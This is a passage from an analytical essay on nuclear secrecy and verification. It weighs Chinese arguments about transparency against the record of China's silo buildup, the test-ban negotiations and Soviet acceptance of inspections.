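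China's silos show that an arsenal can depend less on concealment as it grows. If all 320 held a missile with one warhead, an attacker who knew the position of every silo could destroy 90 percent of them and still leave 32. If China has filled only 100, the same attack leaves ten, and China benefits from hiding which 100 are filled because the attacker then has to aim at all 320. China therefore now has reason to hide how many launchers are loaded rather than where they are. The US government may know more about this than commercial images reveal, which would make the secrecy less useful to China.

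### Parades, missile tests and the 2025 white paper

If only strong states deter by showing their forces, China should have become more open as it grew stronger. Whether it has depends on what counts as openness. A display, such as a parade or a missile launch, shows others that a weapon exists or works. Usable disclosure gives them facts they could use in a war plan or a force estimate, such as the number and location of weapons and how quickly they could be fired.

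China has certainly displayed more of its strength. In January 2010 it tested a missile-defense interceptor, and state media announced the same day that the test had met its goal and targeted no country. Kardon thought he saw China opening up that year. Wang, in *Evaluating China's New Military Transparency and Openness*, a paper from the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, links a similar change to a broader shift in Chinese foreign policy, from hiding capabilities and biding time to showing self-confidence.

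In September 2024 China launched an ICBM from Hainan into the Pacific, its first such launch since 1980. It notified the United States, France and some other countries beforehand, but not Japan or the Philippines. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed several missiles in public for the first time. In July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometers across the Pacific.

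These events revealed little. The 2010 interceptor test did not show where China kept its nuclear weapons. The advance notice in 2024 made other governments less likely to mistake the launch for an attack, but it did not disclose the size of the force. Kristensen and colleagues believe the submarine fired a JL-2, a missile the Pentagon thinks China's submarines no longer carry on deployment.

The parade gave analysts a clue to which missile China intends for its new silo fields. One vehicle carried a canister marked DF-31BJ, and the "J" probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the military also uses for silos. Another missile at the parade, the DF-61, rode on a launcher that looked identical to the existing DF-41's, so it is hard to tell how much of the missile is new.

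China discloses little more usable information than it used to, and in one respect it discloses less. Since 2017 it has not reported its stocks of separated plutonium, which can be used in reactor fuel and bombs, to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The arms control white paper of November 2025 was China's first statement on nuclear policy since the expansion became public, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre pointed out in *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*. In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office gave no warhead total, did not mention the silo fields, and repeated that China keeps its nuclear capabilities at the "minimum level required for national security" without saying what that level is. It did say that China is improving its early warning, command and control, ability to get through missile defenses, rapid response and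 survivability.

The white paper takes the same position on transparency as Lu, Luo and Teng, that disclosure should be voluntary and that intentions matter more than capabilities. It counts the no-first-use pledge as part of the "most practical" transparency China can offer. But an opponent cannot check such a pledge, and a government planning to break it would still make it. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) concluded that detailed transparency about the arsenal was never likely.

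China accepts inspection in some fields. The white paper reports that by the end of 2024 the country had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member. Most were at civilian factories, and the convention bans chemical weapons for all members, so the inspectors were not counting weapons that China relies on for deterrence.

China's diplomats still argue that nuclear transparency favors the stronger power. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (2025), the delegation to a preparatory meeting for the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty objected to a common reporting format for all nuclear powers, arguing that uniform duties would reinforce the strategic advantages of some countries and undermine the security of others. After the American delegation mentioned that the United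 States had disclosed its warhead numbers twice in four years, the Chinese delegation replied that "China doesn't have over 5,000 nuclear weapons to display". In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), China again asked for transparency on a voluntary and equal basis that would not compromise national security.

The record supports a narrow version of the claim. As China has grown stronger, it has shown more of what impresses others without making its weapons easier to destroy. If the broader version were correct, China would also have disclosed more about the numbers and readiness of its weapons, but it has not.

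A defender of the broader version could answer that China is still the weaker side, with about an eighth of the American stockpile. But then the prediction will be hard to test for a long time. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a Pentagon projection that has not appeared in its last three reports, would be less than half of the current American total. Parity may also be the wrong threshold, because a state that hides its arsenal to protect it can safely say more once enough weapons would survive an attack, however many the other side has. If it waits for parity, it is concerned with rank or with how the comparison looks.

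### Whether secrecy provokes the buildup China fears

Several experts, including Chinese ones, think the secrecy has begun to work against China. When the force was small, secrecy about its size made potential attackers cautious. Now that the force is growing fast, secrecy gives the other side's planners more reason to assume a high number. Schneider, who takes a hawkish view of the Chinese program, quotes Senator Tom Cotton, who concluded from the Pentagon's past underestimates that "it's fair to assume that China will move even faster". Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon made its projection simply by assuming that the force would keep growing at its 2019–2023 rate. If China stated the intended size of its force and planners believed the figure, they would have another basis for their estimates.

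China's silence also leaves the purpose of the buildup unclear. Zhao writes that foreign experts disagree about it. Some see a response to American missile defense and precision weapons, while others see a turn toward a more aggressive strategy, which might compel the United States to enlarge its own forces substantially. He recommends that Beijing explain its concerns and recognize those of its rivals. He also observes that if China built the silos mainly because of American capabilities, it had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

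The United States has already started to react. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, reports that American strategists are discussing both deploying more warheads to target the new silos and a missile defense system, the Golden Dome, to counter Chinese and Russian programs. Twelve years earlier, Wu had explained the benefits of concealment. He now argues that China, which has traditionally put building up its forces ahead of reassuring others, should give reassurance more weight as those forces grow.

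In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang explains that China officially attributes its nuclear modernization to fears that other nuclear powers' weapons have eroded its ability to retaliate. He adds that measures to reduce nuclear risks cannot replace a consensus among the major powers that they are all vulnerable to one another. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), which sets out China's proposals for the same conference, treats offensive forces and missile defenses as inseparable.

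This answer has some merit. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned well before the silos appeared that American capabilities might push China to expand its force or plan to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack. Zhao is less convinced that such pressures are the main cause. China did not expand its arsenal much after President Reagan announced a vast missile defense program in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and American improvements since then have been gradual and fairly open. Hundreds of silos help against a surprise attack, but there are cheaper ways to get past missile defenses.

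Zhao thinks the main motive was political. In a later essay, which Semafor summarized in *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, he attributes the buildup largely to a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. If he is right, Beijing was trying to impress Washington with a program it would not acknowledge, and the secrecy is harder to explain as military prudence.

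It is hard to say how much of the American reaction is due to secrecy. Washington would probably have responded to 320 new silos even if Beijing had announced them in advance, because its targeting plans depend on the silos' existence. But openness could change the margin planners add because they do not know whether China will stop at 700 warheads or 1,500. China could try to reduce that margin by declaring a ceiling while keeping its weapons' locations secret. Even this limited disclosure would be dangerous for a country with 20 weapons, since an attacker would learn how few weapons it had to find. The risk is much smaller with 600, although the declaration might not convince anyone without some form of verification.

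China's diplomats would answer that an arsenal of 600 is safe only against today's defenses. In the illustration above, 114 weapons survived when the attacker had located 90 percent of the arsenal. A missile defense able to stop 100 warheads would let only 14 through, compared with 230 if the attacker had located half, so secrecy would again matter a great deal. This helps explain the condition Wu attaches to his advice. He writes that Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept that they share an interest in reducing risks until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He therefore asks the United States to restrain both its offensive weapons and its missile defenses and to accept its vulnerability to Chinese retaliation, though he sees the debate in Washington moving the other way.

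## What each side learns when one has better satellites

The third claim is that when two states exchange the same information, the one with better intelligence benefits more. This seems counterintuitive, because a state that already knows a lot about its rival has less to learn.

### The value of a disclosure

One way to measure the military value of a disclosure is to multiply the uncertainty it removes by the receiver's ability to act on the information, so a state gains nothing from a fact it already knew or cannot use.

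Suppose A and B each have 100 missiles. A has good satellites and estimates that B has between 90 and 110. B has poor satellites and estimates that A has between 50 and 150. If both declare their true totals and believe each other, A's estimate narrows by 20 missiles and B's by 100, so B learns five times as much.

The value of the exchange to each side is the amount it learns multiplied by its ability to act on the information, rated from 0 to 1. If both sides score 0.5, the exchange is worth 10 to A and 50 to B. If A scores 0.9 and B only 0.1, it is worth 18 to A and 10 to B. A gains more than B only if it is more than five times as able to use what it learns. America's better satellites, taken alone, are a reason to expect China to learn more from an equal exchange, so the Chinese claim holds only if something else outweighs that.

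### Why the better-informed side may still gain more

The example assumed that each side believed the other's declaration. A state with good satellites can check a declaration against its own images, while a state without them has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose A checks B's declaration and narrows the range of its estimate from 20 missiles to 4. B cannot check A's and fears a trick, so it narrows its range only from 100 to 60. B has still learned more, since its range shrank by 40 missiles and A's by 16, but A now needs an advantage of only 2.5 to 1 in its ability to act.

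The better-equipped side can also combine a disclosure with what it already knows. A declared total largely duplicates a satellite count, so it is less informative to a side with good satellites, but it becomes more useful alongside a list of known missile locations. Suppose each side declares 100 missiles. If A has located 92 of B's, A learns that eight remain and can keep searching until it has found them. If B has located 20 of A's, B learns that 80 are missing but has no means of finding them.

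A third answer, which has little to do with satellites, is that the United States already publishes so much about its forces that its next declaration may contain little that is new. If B could already put A's total between 95 and 105 from A's own publications, an exchange of declarations would reduce B's uncertainty by 10 and A's by 20. China would then be right to see the exchange as lopsided, but the reason would be that the United States had already disclosed most of its information and received nothing in return. Counting those earlier disclosures, China may well have learned more than the United States.

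Some of what Americans do not know about China is publicly available. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher 2019) cites the China scholar David Shambaugh's view that the PLA is fairly open about many subjects in its Chinese-language publications, which American scholars rarely use.

The Chinese claim is therefore weakest for things that satellites can count, and much stronger for nuclear warheads, which satellites cannot count inside a silo or a depot. Washington would probably learn a good deal from a Chinese declaration of warhead numbers, if it believed them.

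### National technical means in the test-ban talks

Governments argued about unequal intelligence most directly when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and some states thought it would also freeze the lead of those that had tested most. To detect violations, the negotiators designed the International Monitoring System, a network of 321 stations that record seismic waves, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material. Every member state has a right to the data. If the data leave doubt about an event, a member can ask for an on-site inspection.

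The negotiators disagreed about what evidence a state could use to request an inspection. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national technical means altogether. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the talks, gives two main reasons for their opposition, which several non-aligned states shared: only a few states would have access to the information, and accepting it might legitimize espionage techniques in which Western countries were ahead. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that using national technical means to trigger inspections would put most members in "an extremely unequal position".

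By June 1996 Sha had softened this position. He wanted the international system to provide the primary basis for an inspection request, because the treaty organization would calibrate and certify its equipment. National technical means could supplement it if the data were technical, reliable, verifiable and lawfully obtained. He noted that these capabilities varied greatly from country to country, and he categorically rejected inspections triggered by human intelligence (spies and informants). The United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996) summarizes the speech.

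Although China tried to limit some monitoring, it also argued until the end for adding a dedicated network of satellites, and sensors for the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, to the international system. The satellites would have given every member images that only a few states could otherwise collect. Gallagher explains that the United States thought the proposal needlessly expensive because it already had its own reconnaissance satellites. Most other states did not want to pay for it either.

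The American case for national technical means was serious. A government planning a secret test could study the international stations, work out what they were likely to miss, and design the explosion accordingly. It could not do this with American satellites and intercepts, because it did not know their full capabilities. Wu's case for hiding Chinese missiles rests on the same reasoning. The Clinton administration also had a domestic reason. It expected that, without clear permission to use their own information, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would tell the Senate that the treaty was unverifiable.

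Other delegations looked for a compromise. France proposed giving the two kinds of evidence different weight. Australia suggested that an inspection based on data from the international system go ahead unless two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council voted against it, and that one based only on national technical means require two-thirds in favor. South Africa wanted the treaty organization to evaluate national data itself. The United States rejected these proposals and called the issue a "treaty breaker".

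It got most of what it wanted. Under the final text, a state may base its request on the international system, on "any relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. The main restriction is that the state must have obtained the information in a way consistent with generally recognized principles of international law. Russia understood this to exclude espionage. On August 9, 1996, the Dutch chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, listed the safeguards against abuse, such as a duty to refrain from unfounded requests. His list appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996).

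China accepted this reluctantly. *The Return of Nuclear Testing* (Alam and Singh, 2026) reports that Sha later complained that the treaty had put national technical means on a par with the international system.

### The vote on inspections

After conceding on evidence, China concentrated on how the 51-member Executive Council would vote to authorize an inspection. The negotiators considered several voting rules.

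| Rule | Supporters | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| An inspection goes ahead unless a majority objects | United States, as its first preference | 26 against, to stop it |
| A simple majority must approve | Ramaker's drafts of May and June 1996 | 26 in favor |
| At least 30 members must approve | Final treaty | 30 in favor |
| Three-fifths must approve | Britain, France and Russia, as a compromise China would accept | 31 in favor |
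| Two-thirds must approve | China | 34 in favor |

The first two rules look alike, but an undecided member that abstains helps the inspection go ahead under the first and helps block it under the second.

The final rule is halfway between the draft and China's preferred rule. Under the treaty, 22 council members can block an inspection by withholding their approval. The draft required 26, and China's proposal would have required 18. If every member from North America and Europe voted for an inspection, they would have 17 votes and need 13 more from other regions.

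A high voting threshold offers some protection against unequal intelligence, because a state that knows something nobody else can check still has to persuade 29 other governments. ACRONYM expected that the council would usually find data from the international system more persuasive, because many members would regard them as more objective.

China won this concession because the other nuclear powers wanted its signature. Sha told the Americans in August that China could not sign without a change, and ACRONYM describes the new threshold as the only substantive amendment to the June draft. Zou Yunhua wrote in the 1998 report *China and the CTBT Negotiations* that China held firm on two issues late in the talks, the abuse of inspections and the requirement that every state able to test join before the treaty could take effect.

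States' positions did not always match the quality of their intelligence, however. Russia, which had capable satellites, also wanted a strict voting rule and, like Israel, was especially worried about sensitive sites. Egypt had much weaker intelligence than either superpower and shared some of China's concern about national technical means. But it wanted inspections to go as smoothly as possible once a state had requested them, and objected to requiring the council's approval at all. A government's fear of inspection seems to depend at least as much on what it has to hide as on how well it can monitor others.

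### Accusations that others cannot check

China had a recent reason to distrust American intelligence. In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship, which waited near the Gulf for weeks, unable to unload. China agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and the United States declined to apologize.

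The incident supports Sha's objection in one respect, because a state with better intelligence can be wrong and still harm another state before anyone else has examined the evidence. But an inspection cleared China. Without one, the dispute would have remained one government's word against another's. A weaker state that expects false accusations therefore has some reason to want inspections, if the inspectors look only for what the accuser alleges.

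A more recent accusation remains unresolved. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He alleged that China had used decoupling, which means setting off an explosion inside a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Newsday reported that China's ambassador called the accusation completely unfounded and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

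The head of the test-ban organization said its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on that date, but the alleged test may have been too small to detect. Weitz, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, puts its yield at about five tons of conventional explosive, or one two-hundredth of a kiloton. In 1994 the United States had asked for a monitoring system that could detect explosions down to a few kilotons or less. Weitz adds that the American government may have unreleased evidence, from intercepts or human sources, for example.

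The case bears out the warnings both sides gave in Geneva. The United States said that a violator could stay below the international system's threshold, and China said that a few states would make accusations from evidence that others could not examine. An inspection might help to decide who is right, but no state can demand one because the treaty is not in force. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

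### How far China has caught up

In 1996, at the time of the test-ban talks, China's photographic satellites stayed in orbit for a few weeks at most and returned their film to earth in capsules. In 2025 the US Space Force credited China with more than 500 satellites capable of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. That total includes both small commercial satellites and large military ones, so it does not measure quality. Still, China can now photograph American bases and follow ships across the Pacific in ways it could not when Sha complained about unequal capabilities.

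Besides satellites, the United States has long experience with intercepts and undersea sensors, and it has allies near China that can host its equipment. China has no similar set of allies near the American mainland, but it needs them less for many purposes because so much about American forces is public.

Commercial satellites have made images available to governments and researchers who could not afford satellites of their own. This helps states with poor intelligence, but it exposes secretive states more than open ones. Private researchers used such images to find China's silo fields, and others have used them to follow construction at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Alam and Singh report new tunnels, buildings and drilling rigs there, which suggest greater readiness to test but do not prove that China intends to. China can buy or collect similar images of the American test site in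 Nevada, but the more the United States has already described its work there, the less China would learn from them.

China has also gained from the shared system it preferred in 1996. Alam and Singh list 11 monitoring stations on Chinese territory, six of which the test-ban organization has certified. Once the treaty is in force, China will be entitled to data from the whole network in return for what its own stations provide. The side with poorer sensors gains more from this kind of openness, because the other side could have collected much of the information alone.

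If China objected to national technical means mainly because its satellites were poor, its objection should now be weaker. Beijing could use its own images to support a request to inspect another state, and it would need only 29 other votes. It might still object for the other reason it gave in the 1990s, that allowing such evidence would help legitimize espionage against China.

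## The Soviet Union: a weaker power that refused inspectors and later admitted them

Until about 1970, the Soviet Union had far fewer weapons that could reach the United States than the United States had that could reach it, and it rejected most proposals for inspection as espionage. By 1988, American inspectors were working at Soviet missile bases. The Soviet case shows both what happened when the stronger side learned what a weaker state was hiding and what led that state to accept inspectors.

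### Open Skies

On July 21, 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them without limit. He wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and to reduce Soviet secrecy, according to *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, gave a "100 percent negative" answer at the buffet afterward, according to Bohlen's (1955) *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said the flights would merely let each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had. Eisenhower remarked to Marshal Zhukov that he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true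 in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

Moscow had its own inspection plan. Khrushchev said that inspectors at ports and airports would reveal any forward movement of forces, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). These inspectors could have seen an army assembling, but they would have learned much less about where the Soviet Union kept its bombers. In March 1956 Moscow also turned down a trial of Open Skies over a strip 300 miles long and 100 miles wide, according to an American chronology that the advocacy group ICAAD has put online.

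Sergei Khrushchev (2000) writes in *Nikita Khrushchev's son remembers a great turning point of the Cold War* that his father turned the plan down to hide Soviet weakness, which he thought might encourage a Western nuclear attack. The Americans suspected instead that the Soviet Union was hiding something dangerous. Sergei was writing 45 years later, but his account matches how his father behaved when American U-2 spy planes began crossing Soviet territory in July 1956. Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach the planes, and Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled, in an interview that the National Security Archive has published, that Khrushchev resisted calls to protest because "this will show our weakness".

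### The missile gap

Khrushchev hid the weakness with boasts. In Britain in April 1956 he claimed that Soviet missiles could hit any spot in the world, which Troyanovsky says was untrue. He later said that the country was about to produce missiles like sausages.

Many Americans believed him. In August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a "gap" in which American missiles would lag dangerously behind, and thought the worst years would be 1960 to 1964 (Kennedy 1958, *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). American intelligence at one point projected 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on launchers by mid-1961, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a retrospective from the National Security Agency.

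The U-2 could not settle the matter because it photographed only the land along its route. Soviet air defenses shot one down on May 1, 1960, during the program's twenty-fourth flight over the country, but that August the United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite. The CIA concluded in a 1975 essay that spies, intercepts and photographs together closed the information gap in late 1961.

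The national intelligence estimate of September 1961, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Analysts knew what to look for because they had found that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test ranges. They thought they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely deployment areas, but this coverage was enough to rule out a force of hundreds.

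Washington then made its findings public. On October 21, 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told a business audience in Virginia that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many other ways to strike. Even after a surprise attack, he said, it could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could by striking first. Time printed long excerpts and noted that President Kennedy had approved the speech. Real Time 1960s quotes Gilpatric as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said the speech was aimed partly at Moscow, which was threatening Western access to Berlin, and partly at America's allies.

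### What exposure cost Moscow

Khrushchev's fear of a first strike had some basis. According to The American Prospect (1994), military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy in July 1961 on plans for a preemptive attack, and some of them apparently believed that American missile superiority might make one feasible in late 1963. Documents at the National Security Archive show that in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed contingency planning for a limited first strike on the "handful" of Soviet ICBMs. He acknowledged the risks, and Kennedy never ordered such an attack.

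The illustration used earlier for China's arsenal shows why the planners were interested. An attacker that destroys 90 percent of the launchers it has located leaves about 14 out of 25 intact if it has located half of them, and about five if it has located 90 percent. But the ICBMs were only a small part of the Soviet force. The September estimate also included 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of NATO countries, and bombers and missile submarines that could attack the United States. An American president who destroyed every ICBM would still have expected terrible losses, especially in Europe.

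Exposure also meant that Khrushchev, who already knew his forces were inferior, could no longer hide it by boasting. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the imbalance as the most serious problem on his mind before he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. Shorter-range missiles in Cuba could partly substitute for the ICBMs he lacked.

The bluff had also hurt the Soviet Union. The myth of a missile gap raised tensions and contributed to American missile deployments in Europe, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. Those deployments included the Jupiter missiles in Turkey that the Soviet defense minister complained to Khrushchev about in 1962. Yet the United States kept expanding its forces even when it knew the Soviet Union was weaker. Gilpatric announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more production capacity for Minuteman missiles in the same speech in which he exposed Soviet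 weakness.

This episode is good evidence that disclosure exposes weakness, although the Soviet Union disclosed nothing in 1961. Its refusal of Open Skies delayed American knowledge of that weakness by about six years, and for much of that time the Americans overestimated how many missiles it had and built up their own forces in response.

### Three inspections or seven

In negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests, the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. Moscow at first insisted that the visits be voluntary, because inspectors could use compulsory ones to collect information unrelated to testing.

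By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year, and the United States had come down to seven. The difference mattered a good deal for catching a series of tests. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of picking it and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If ten were tests, three inspections would have about a 50 percent chance of picking at least one, and seven would have about an 81 percent chance.

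It is harder to see why four more visits would have endangered Soviet security. If inspectors could be kept to a small area around each tremor, the extra visits would have revealed little. According to a secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite in their appendix, Moscow mainly feared that access to its territory would reveal targets for an attack on its nuclear forces, and secondarily feared having an authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control. A government worried about setting a precedent might have seen even a few inspections as dangerous.

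The two sides did not resolve the dispute. In August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned only the tests each could monitor from outside the other's territory, which were those in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty did not cover underground tests.

Ideology alone does not explain Moscow's objection. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to protect, and in talks on limiting missiles in the mid-1960s it proposed inspections of declared missiles and the factories that made them.

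### Accepting satellites

Satellites made it possible to limit missiles without inspectors. In 1964 the United States had proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections, and Moscow refused. In the strategic arms agreements of 1972, the two sides limited silos and submarines instead of missiles, because satellites could count silos and submarines but could not reliably count the missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other "national technical means" of verification, or impede them by deliberate concealment.

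For Moscow this was a large change from 1955. It now promised not to obstruct photography of its territory from above, although by then it could do little to stop foreign satellites and had its own. But *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) notes that the Soviet Union later violated the second strategic arms agreement by encrypting data from missile tests.

### Accepting inspectors

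The Soviet leadership accepted inspectors on its territory only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation at talks on European security, argued that inspections would teach Moscow important things about American forces. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganized some Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The civilian members outvoted him, and he left to discuss inspections with the Americans.

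The resulting Stockholm Document of September 1986 covered large military exercises and troop movements in Europe. Each of the 35 participating states had to accept up to three inspections a year. Up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of a request and stay for 48 hours, but the host could keep them out of sensitive places, including defense installations.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went further. It eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the destruction of missiles and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also carry out up to 185 short-notice inspections at listed sites: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

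One factory nearly prevented a deal because it made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and had also made the banned SS-20, which had an almost identical first stage. If inspectors had opened every canister, they would have learned a lot about the permitted missile. American engineers therefore developed an X-ray scanner for the factory's exit. It measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, and revealed little else. Soviet officials remained wary and later accused the Americans of taking images a few centimeters larger than the rules allowed.

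### American fears of Soviet inspectors

The United States also had secrets to protect. In 1951 the CIA estimated that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from what inspectors happened to see, because Soviet society was closed. It also estimated that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. During the freeze talks of the 1960s, American officials privately decided that inspections of some production facilities would not be in their interest. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and wanted the moral high ground.

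In the early INF talks the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", a position that became awkward when Moscow began to agree. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories, while the American proposal kept inspectors outside the gates. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs. But American officials worried about exposing stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes, and the CIA suggested having no on-site inspections at all. Critics called the original American demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The United States was protecting technologies in which it led, so a technological lead can also be a reason to refuse inspectors.

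### Why Moscow changed its mind

One explanation is that the Soviet Union had become strong enough to risk openness. It had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers in 1961, but a later American estimate published by the State Department put the number at 205 to 235 in mid-1964. By 1972 it had about 1,600, against 1,054 for the United States, which still led in bombers and warheads. Revealing some locations mattered less for a force of that size, as the Chinese argument implies.

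The timing fits the argument less well. Moscow accepted satellite monitoring when it reached rough parity, but it kept inspectors out for another 14 years. Parity may have been necessary for the INF Treaty, but something else must explain why Moscow admitted inspectors when it did. Akhromeyev still feared exposure in 1986, even though the Soviet Union and its allies had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO.

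A change of leadership fits the timing better. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, which independent scholars put at 15 to 17 percent of Soviet output in the late 1980s. Inspections also gave him a way to see what his own generals were doing. Eduard Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, wrote in his memoir that the opposition to inspections was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean failings that threatened the positions of Soviet officials more than the country's defense. Shevardnadze had argued against those officials, so his account is not neutral. Economic need alone explains the change less well, because military spending had been a heavy burden for years before Moscow accepted inspectors.

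Soviet agencies also reviewed the risks of inspection in the mid-1980s and concluded that they had exaggerated the dangers. But they were partly judging a different kind of inspection, since the listed sites and the scanner made the INF inspections safer than the unrestricted access Moscow had refused. The two governments also started with weapons they were about to destroy. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the governments applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake.

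The Soviet case therefore best supports the Chinese argument for the years when Moscow had few missiles and an opponent was considering how to destroy them. It gives much less support to the idea that a state must catch up in every respect before it can admit inspectors. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders agreed to inspections they had refused for thirty years, even though their economy was stagnating and their military technology was falling behind in important fields.

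## Treaties that freeze an advantage: the NPT, the test ban and the fissile material cutoff

The Soviet Union was far behind in intercontinental missiles when it rejected the American freeze proposal of 1964. A freeze would have kept it well behind, but eight years later it was ahead. The fourth Chinese claim, that agreements preserve the leader's advantage, generalizes from cases like this.

China has faced this problem in three nuclear agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The test-ban treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions. A proposed fissile material cutoff treaty would end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons.

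### When a freeze hurts the weaker side

A freeze stops additions and leaves existing stocks and knowledge in place. Whether this harms the weaker side depends on what the two sides would have done otherwise. Suppose A has 1,000 missiles and B has 100. A freeze holds A's lead at 900 missiles, or 10 to 1. Without a freeze, ten years might change the balance in any of these ways:

| Additions per year without a freeze | A after ten years | B after ten years | A's lead | Effect of a freeze on B |
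|---|---|---|---|---|
| A none, B 50 | 1,000 | 600 | 400, or 1.7 to 1 | Harmful |
| A 150, B 10 | 2,500 | 200 | 2,300, or 12.5 to 1 | Helpful |
| A 60, B 20 | 1,600 | 300 | 1,300, or 5.3 to 1 | Depends on the measure |

A freeze keeps the weaker state, B, from catching up if the stronger state, A, has stopped building and B has not, but it protects B if A is pulling away. If A adds 60 missiles a year and B adds 20, A's lead grows in number of missiles but can shrink as a ratio, so the two governments could disagree in good faith about which of them a freeze would favor.

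B may also care more about its own total than about A's. If 1,000 missiles are enough for A to attack every target in B, another 1,500 add little to the danger, and B may prefer 200 missiles against A's 2,500 to 100 against A's 1,000.

A ceiling set above both sides' current levels instead lets the weaker side catch up. If each side may have up to 1,500 missiles, and A adds 100 a year while B adds 50, A has to stop after five years and B can continue for another 23, until the two are equal. The leader reaches a common ceiling first unless the weaker side overtakes it before then.

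### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT froze the number of states with a recognized right to nuclear weapons. It let the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, although they promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire any. The treaty set no limit on the size of the five arsenals.

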